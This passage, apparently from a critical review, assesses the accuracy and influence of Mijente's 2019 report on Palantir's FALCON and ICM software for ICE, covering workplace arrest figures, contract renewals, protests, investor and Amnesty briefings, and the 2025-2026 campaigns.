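Mijente gave the number of workplace arrests as 2,304 "from fiscal year 2017 to 2018", an increase of 640 percent. The total belongs to fiscal 2018 alone, which ran from October 2017 to September 2018. Otherwise the figures are sound, and match those in Vice's *ICE arrests at workplaces skyrocketed 640% this year* (2018). ICE's *Worksite Enforcement* has the breakdown, which includes audits of employers' paperwork:

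| HSI workplace enforcement | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 1,691 | 6,848 | 305% |
| Audits started | 1,360 | 5,981 | 340% |
| Criminal arrests | 139 | 779 | 460% |
| Administrative arrests | 172 | 1,525 | 787% |
| All arrests | 311 | 2,304 | 641% |

In a September 2020 letter to Amnesty International, Palantir wrote that HSI made 44,069 arrests in 2018 and that "only 3.5%" of them, 1,525, were civil arrests of undocumented workers. For comparison, it added that HSI had arrested 3,191 child predators in the same period.

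Both sides' figures were correct. Workplace arrests rose more than sevenfold in a year, but they started from only 311, so they remained a small part of HSI's work.

Mijente's figure leaves out that low starting point and that a third of the arrests were criminal. It is also poor evidence about Palantir. HSI had FALCON in both years, so having the software cannot by itself explain the jump. The difference was policy, since ICE had committed in late 2017 to more workplace enforcement. FALCON may have made it easier to open four times as many investigations, but arrest totals aren't enough to tell whether it did.

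Palantir's 3.5 percent figure leaves out the 779 criminal arrests at workplaces. Including them raises the share to 5.2 percent. They belong in the count because WNYC found that most of the people charged were undocumented workers, not their employers. Jacinta González of Mijente similarly told Vice, speaking about Mississippi, that the government could treat workers as criminals by prosecuting them for working without documents. Palantir's figure also excludes HSI's civil arrests outside workplaces, such as those in the gang operations.

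Using figures from fiscal 2018 also helped Palantir because they left out the Mississippi raids, which were more than a year old by September 2020. ICE arrested 680 people in those raids in one day, nearly half as many as in all its civil workplace arrests of fiscal 2018. Palantir mentioned the raids only in a footnote, to point out that ICE had promptly released 300 of the 680 on humanitarian grounds.

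### Palantir's defense of workplace enforcement

Palantir did not deny that its customer raided workplaces, but in its letter of January 2020 it objected to the word "raids", as HSI did. It said the operations were planned, usually followed months or years of investigation, and mainly targeted crimes such as fraud and the exploitation of workers. It also rejected the claim that arresting a parent at work amounted to family separation, arguing that by that reasoning, arresting a parent for any offence would violate human rights.

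Palantir was right that the operations were planned, and Mijente's evidence does not show that they were unlawful. But the planning does little to distance Palantir from them, because the longer HSI spends building a case, the more use it has for case files and search tools. The results also fit poorly with a focus on crime, since two thirds of the workplace arrests in fiscal 2018 were civil.

In the September letter, Palantir wrote that HSI sometimes used ICM in workplace enforcement for "logistical and case information management purposes". It described FALCON separately, as a tool for analysis in support of criminal investigations, and did not mention it in connection with workplaces.

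The 7-Eleven email is hard to reconcile with this account. The New York supervisor wanted team leaders to use FALCON during the operation to report on people they met in the shops. Sharing the teams' positions might count as logistics, but reporting on those people was part of the enforcement. The Mississippi affidavit is easier to reconcile with Palantir's account. Palantir could say that Tipline was serving a criminal investigation, since knowingly hiring unauthorised workers is a crime, although that investigation ended in the mass arrest of workers.

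Palantir declined to comment when WNYC asked about the emails in July 2019. ICE would not discuss its use of the software either, citing law enforcement "sensitivities".

Courtney Bowman, Palantir's director of privacy and civil liberties, signed the September letter and was more candid about the principle. Bowman wrote that the administration had directed HSI to expand its civil enforcement, and that many Palantir employees, "myself included", thought HSI should use its resources only against violent crime and dangerous criminal organisations. Bowman's account of the facts is close to Mijente's, but they disagreed about whether Palantir should therefore stop.

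### FALCON's last years and the records released since

HSI replaced FALCON in late 2022 with an in-house system called RAVEn. In the internal page that 404 Media published, Palantir wrote that FALCON had almost 3,700 active users at the end, about three times the number of licences ICE bought in 2011. It said RAVEn had only a small fraction of that number by autumn 2024, after five years of development. Palantir had been lobbying HSI to return to commercial software, so it had an interest in making RAVEn look bad. FALCON's user count is more useful here because it suggests that HSI staff routinely used the software by 2022.

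Just Futures Law, which had reviewed the Mega papers for Mijente, obtained more detail through a FOIA lawsuit it filed in 2019. According to Documented's *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech — and Palantir Is Public Enemy No. 1* (2025), the records show that HSI agents used Palantir's technology between 2014 and 2022 to map mobile phone data, sort through public and private records, and analyse student visas and flights. The Guardian's 2025 report on the same records described location tracking and licence scanning. It also described a Palantir employee whose job was to train agents before the Super Bowl in February 2019.

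The location tracking fits the New York supervisor's plan to follow the teams through the app. The training session supports Mijente's claim that Palantir did more than "passively" sell software, because an employee prepared agents for a particular event. It is weaker support for the claim about real-time help, since the employee trained agents before a football match and did not assist them during a raid. The link to the April 2018 arrests in New York and Tennessee depends on the dates. ICE arrested 2,304 people at workplaces in fiscal 2018, and it is unknown how many of them it would have missed without FALCON.

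## Press coverage and use in campaigns

Mijente published its report the morning after the Mississippi raids. The timing was probably coincidental, since ICE had not announced the raids beforehand, but it gave journalists a reason to cover the report that day. Axios' *Report blasts Palantir for ICE work, Trump ties* mentions the 680 arrests in its second paragraph.

The raids had little influence on the rest of the coverage. Axios focused mostly on Palantir's contracts and on people who had moved between Peter Thiel's companies and the Trump administration, which González called a "revolving door". The Next Web covered the report four days later and did not mention Mississippi. Neither outlet connected Palantir's software to the raids, because Mijente did not publicise the court affidavit about the tip line until October.

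Axios pointed out that Mijente did not suggest Palantir was breaking any laws. Mijente came closest when it cited the American Civil Liberties Union's claim that sharing licence-plate data with ICE violated local law and ICE policy, but that claim accused local police and ICE. The Next Web called Palantir's tools "illegal, unconstitutional surveillance portals", which Mijente had not argued. The Next Web's headline also misleadingly used a figure of $1.5 billion, about sixteen times ICE's share of the contracts. The article named the Border Patrol as a customer, though Mijente's table lists no contract with it.

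Palantir did not answer questions from the Mercury News. The newspaper reported that Mijente had not sought the company's comment because Palantir had refused to meet, so the report contains no reply from Palantir. This is a weak excuse, because Mijente could have sent written questions. Palantir had answered the New York Times in December 2018, and in 2020 it answered two human rights organisations at length.

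### What happened to the two contracts

Mijente gave campaigners two dates to target, the ICM contract's expiry on 25 September 2019 and FALCON's renewal on 27 November, but ICE kept both systems.

ICE had decided to keep Palantir's ICM system before Mijente published its report. FCW's *ICE extends Palantir's case management contract* (2019) reports that in May 2019 ICE asked whether any other company could support the system, but told bidders it assumed that "transitioning is not feasible at this time". Four companies replied, and ICE (2019) concluded that none of them had the capabilities it needed. ICE's written justification for staying with Palantir is dated 22 July, seventeen days before Mijente's report came out.

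ICE posted the justification on 19 August, with more than five weeks left on the old contract. It had blacked out the price, but Mijente told Vice that anyone could copy and paste the hidden figure. The new order was worth up to $49,874,018.14 over one year and two optional years, or roughly $16.6 million a year. FCW estimated that ICE had paid about $10 million a year for the system since 2014.

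The order ran for the full three years and ICE committed $43.6 million, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract records. The record lists the order as openly competed, although only one company bid. In September 2022 ICE hired Palantir for another five years, for up to $95.9 million. #NoTechForICE's *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026) puts the maximum at $176.5 million after ICE added ImmigrationOS and other tools, starting in April 2025.

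The November date mattered less than Mijente suggested. ICE's notice for the FALCON contract had set out a base period and two 12-month options, so ICE only had to take up the first option to keep the system running. Chavez reminded Mijente's readers of the date in October 2019, at the end of the article on Mississippi. Two and a half years later, ICE was still paying Palantir to run FALCON. HigherGov (2022) lists an order that extended support for six months beyond 27 May 2022, with an option for six more, while HSI moved to RAVEn. There is no sign that the protests influenced the change.

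### Protests, pledges and lost sponsors

Much of the pressure on Palantir began before the report. In 2018, more than 200 Palantir employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work for ICE, according to a Washington Post account cited in The Daily Beast's *Secretive Tech Company Palantir Doubles Down on Its ICE Contracts*. That October, Mark Borkowski, the head of acquisition at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said at an industry event that the wider resistance among technology workers was "a huge issue for us in terms of access to market".

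*Human Rights Risks Briefing* (Muñoz Quick, 2019), a paper for investors, lists sponsorships Palantir lost in 2019 and a petition from its employees. In June a privacy law conference at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped the company as a sponsor after more than 140 academics signed a letter. In August the Grace Hopper Celebration, a large conference for women in technology, also dropped Palantir as a sponsor. Lesbians Who Tech, a professional network, dropped it as a sponsor of its job fair. More than 60 Palantir employees petitioned management to give the profits from the ICE contracts to charity.

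The renewal set off further protests. Business Insider reported that a Bay Area coalition against immigration detention had called an emergency protest at Palantir's Palo Alto offices for the Friday after ICE posted the documents. In September, more than 1,200 students at 17 universities and colleges pledged not to work for Palantir until it stopped working with ICE.

It is hard to credit any of this to the report. The employees' letter and the Berkeley decision came before it, and Muñoz Quick attributes the lost sponsorships to Palantir's work with ICE without mentioning Mijente's research. The student pledge best matches what Mijente wanted, since Mijente used the report to appeal to technology workers and the pledge threatened Palantir's supply of new ones. But Mijente was also leading No Tech for ICE, so its organisers could have made the same appeal without the 46-page report. In any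 case, the pledge came after ICE had decided to renew with Palantir.

### The argument reaches investors

After the renewal, critics put more effort into persuading Palantir's investors. González made the argument in human rights terms in an OpenGlobalRights article, *When technology facilitates ICE raids that violate rights, who is responsible?* The article uses the same cases as Mijente's report, without naming it, and is more accurate in two places. González wrote that the 2017 operation against sponsors "resulted in 443 arrests", without calling them all relatives, and that ICE had cancelled Operation Mega.

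González was less accurate on other details. She described Mega as a workplace raid and put the number of 7-Eleven stores in the hundreds, when it was nearly a hundred. She also wrote that ICE would "likely arrest, detain, prosecute, and deport far fewer people" without technology like Palantir's. That may be true, but it is hard to prove, and she gave examples of ICE using the software rather than evidence of what would have happened without it.

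The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited Palantir to respond to this article. Palantir, which had ignored the Mercury News the previous August, replied with a letter in January 2020 defending its work for ICE.

Muñoz Quick's briefing came out in November 2019. She was the director of the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, whose members then managed nearly $4 trillion. The briefing takes a great deal from Mijente, often in nearly the same words, including the contract total, the 2011 arrest figures and the claim about "real-time technical support". Its endnotes name only Mijente's 2018 report, *Who's Behind ICE?*

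Muñoz Quick repeated some of Mijente's mistakes along with its text. She wrote that ICE had used ICM to arrest "443 family members" and listed Mega, which did not take place, among raids in which agents had used FALCON. She gave the correct year for the rise in workplace arrests, but counted almost 800 criminal arrests as part of the 1,525 civil ones. In a table of human rights at risk, she wrote that ICE itself monitored calls, texts and social media. This was more accurate than Mijente's text, which had wrongly said that ICM did so.

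The briefing also contains evidence that Mijente's ICE chapter lacked. In a contract document for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters service that searches public and commercial records, ICE required that the database "be able to interface with FALCON". This is good evidence of commercial data reaching a Palantir system, but Muñoz Quick used it to support a claim specifically about licence plates, which the quoted passage does not mention.

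Mijente had argued that anyone who supports a fascist agenda is complicit in it. Muñoz Quick instead used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company may cause a harm itself, contribute to a harm that someone else commits, or merely be linked to it through a customer. A company that contributes should stop and help the victims obtain a remedy. A company that is only linked to the harm should use its influence over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. Whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it should have known, and what it did to prevent it.

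This made the argument usable for investors who did not share Mijente's politics. Karp had said that immigration policy was a political challenge and not one for software companies, but under the principles a company has to respect human rights whatever the government's policy. The briefing also pointed out that Palantir had once turned down a tobacco company because it feared the company would use the data to find vulnerable customers, so Palantir was evidently willing to judge what a client might do with its software.

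Muñoz Quick wanted investors to press Palantir to adopt the principles and to stop working with clients such as ICE. Investors got a chance to do so in public when Palantir filed to list its shares in August 2020, although Bloomberg had reported in September 2019 that the company would put off going public for at least three years.

Two weeks later, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2020) issued a second briefing for investors, which repeated Mijente's overstatement that ICE had used Palantir's software to arrest 443 family members. This time the Alliance cited The Intercept, which had reported 443 as the total number of arrests.

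The second briefing also explained why investors would have little power over Palantir. A special class of shares let its three founders keep up to 49.999999 percent of the votes, however many ordinary shares they sold. New shareholders could complain or sell, but they had almost no chance of outvoting the founders on ICE. Palantir warned in its filing that work for customers whose activities "are, or are perceived to be, harmful" could damage its business. Companies routinely list a wide range of possible risks in such filings, so the warning is poor evidence that Mijente had worried Palantir.

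### Amnesty International's report

Amnesty International wrote to Palantir on 10 September 2020 and published *Failing to Do Right* later that month, just before Palantir's stock market listing. The briefing cites Mijente's 2019 report in two footnotes, one supporting the statement that ICE used ICM and FALCON together and the other listing organisations that had written about Palantir's role. The link in one of these footnotes leads to the 2018 report instead.

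Amnesty cited the original documents for the main cases. It cited ICE's plan for the 2017 operation and wrote that ICE had arrested "more than 400 people in an operation targeting parents and caregivers", a claim the evidence supports. It was less careful about Mississippi, where it cited the affidavit but repeated Vice's overstatement that HSI had used Palantir's software to plan the raids.

Amnesty concluded that there was a "high risk" that Palantir was contributing to human rights violations. This wording was sensible because, under the guidance Amnesty used, a contribution has to be substantial, and no published record showed how many of the arrests depended on Palantir's software. But Amnesty could show that the company had good reason to investigate. When Amnesty asked what checks Palantir had made on the ICE contracts, Palantir described its privacy team and made a general promise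 to keep evaluating how customers used the software.

Palantir had argued that civil arrests of workers were a small part of HSI's work. Amnesty answered that a company's impact can be severe even if it affects few people, because severity also depends on how serious and how reversible the harm is. This is a better reply than disputing the percentage, because a parent's deportation is no less serious when HSI made 44,000 other arrests that year.

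Amnesty wanted Palantir to publish details of its safeguards and to consider suspending work that helped civil immigration enforcement until it could show that its technology was not contributing to abuses. Amnesty also called on Congress to investigate. On 30 September, the day Palantir's shares began trading, Fortune published *As Palantir goes public, consider its troubling human rights record* by Bell and Kleinman (2020), who both worked for Amnesty. They credited Mijente and the Investor Alliance for reporting on the company. They also quoted Karp's advice that people should not invest if they thought Palantir would work with regimes that were "abusing human rights", and applied it to the US government.

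The listing went ahead and Palantir kept its contracts. But Palantir responded to Amnesty's questions with the September letter, in which it disputed DHS's own privacy assessments and gave one of its fullest accounts to date of its work for ICE.

### The campaign from 2025

After Palantir took on ImmigrationOS, Mijente's 2025 guide *5 Things You Should Know to Fight Against Palantir* again cited the Mississippi raids and the targeting of children's sponsors, as proof that the company had helped ICE for years. The guide gives no arrest figures for either, so it does not repeat the 2019 mistake about the 443 arrests. Most of it covers newer concerns, such as ICE's access to tax and Social Security records.

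The protests also grew. *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech* (Jensen, 2025) describes demonstrations at Palantir's offices in at least five cities in July 2025 and a rally of hundreds in Newark, where speakers wanted New Jersey to sell its pension fund's Palantir shares. Campaigners in Washington state made a similar demand. The campaigners were responding to ImmigrationOS and, in some cases, to Palantir's work for the Israeli military, neither of which was an issue in Mijente's report.

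By then others had largely absorbed the 2019 research into their own work. A recent Business & Human Rights Resource Centre account of investor pressure on Palantir lists the launch of No Tech for ICE for 2018, the Investor Alliance's briefing for 2019 and Amnesty's work for 2020. It does not list Mijente's report for 2019, although the Investor Alliance's briefing relied heavily on that report.

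In June 2026, Mijente published a successor, *The Tech Behind ICE*, with Just Futures Law and the Surveillance Resistance Lab, a group that studies government surveillance, as part of #NoTechForICE. *The Tech Behind ICE* covers the whole industry, as *Who's Behind ICE?* did. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in Truthout that the researchers tracked ICE and CBP contracts with 11 surveillance companies from 2013 to 2026. Funding for these firms doubled between 2024 and 2025 to more than $310 million, then reached $513 million in 2026.

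The jump in 2026 comes mostly from border spending. #NoTechForICE reports in its summary of the findings that CBP spent $363.4 million on Anduril's surveillance towers in the first half of the year. If the $513 million includes that money, Anduril accounts for about 70 percent of it.

The Palantir figures are harder to interpret. Akram-Boshar gives $81 million from ICE in 2025 and $97 million in 2026, a total of $178 million. That is slightly more than the $176.5 million that #NoTechForICE lists as the maximum value of Palantir's entire multi-year contract. ICE may have other agreements with the company, or one of the counts may include money that ICE has not yet spent. Mijente's 2019 total for ICE was unclear in the same way.

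The 2026 summary describes surveillance more accurately than the 2019 report. It correctly attributes live interception to Pen-Link, not to Palantir's ICM, and says Palantir combines and analyses data. It still calls Palantir "the backbone of ICE data surveillance", much as Mijente did in 2019.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took up the human rights argument with Palantir in 2026. EFF did not name Mijente's report and based its case on newer evidence, especially about ELITE, the map of possible deportation targets. It asked what checks Palantir had made before working for ICE, how the company reviewed the work, and what it had done about reports of misuse.

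Palantir replied that ICE used ELITE for "prioritized enforcement", such as finding people with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. It denied building a master database for ICE or a database of protesters, and pointed to its audit logs and the laws that govern data sharing. It also said that it did not currently work with CBP, a correction EFF accepted.

EFF found the rest of Palantir's response unconvincing. A leaked ELITE guide includes instructions for turning off filters and showing every target in a special operation's dataset, which does not fit well with a tool for finding a few high-priority people. EFF also objected that audit logs protect people only if someone acts on what they record. It had never accused Palantir of building a single central database, and argued that an agent who can search many databases from one screen has little need for a central one.

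Palantir's position had changed a good deal since 2020. It no longer relied on the claim that it did not work for ERO, which had stopped being true. In 2019, Muñoz Quick had faulted the company for having no commitment to international human rights standards, but by 2026 it had publicly embraced the UN Guiding Principles. Investors and human rights groups had asked for this, so their pressure may have had some influence. EFF complained that Palantir could not point to any resulting change in its work for ICE.
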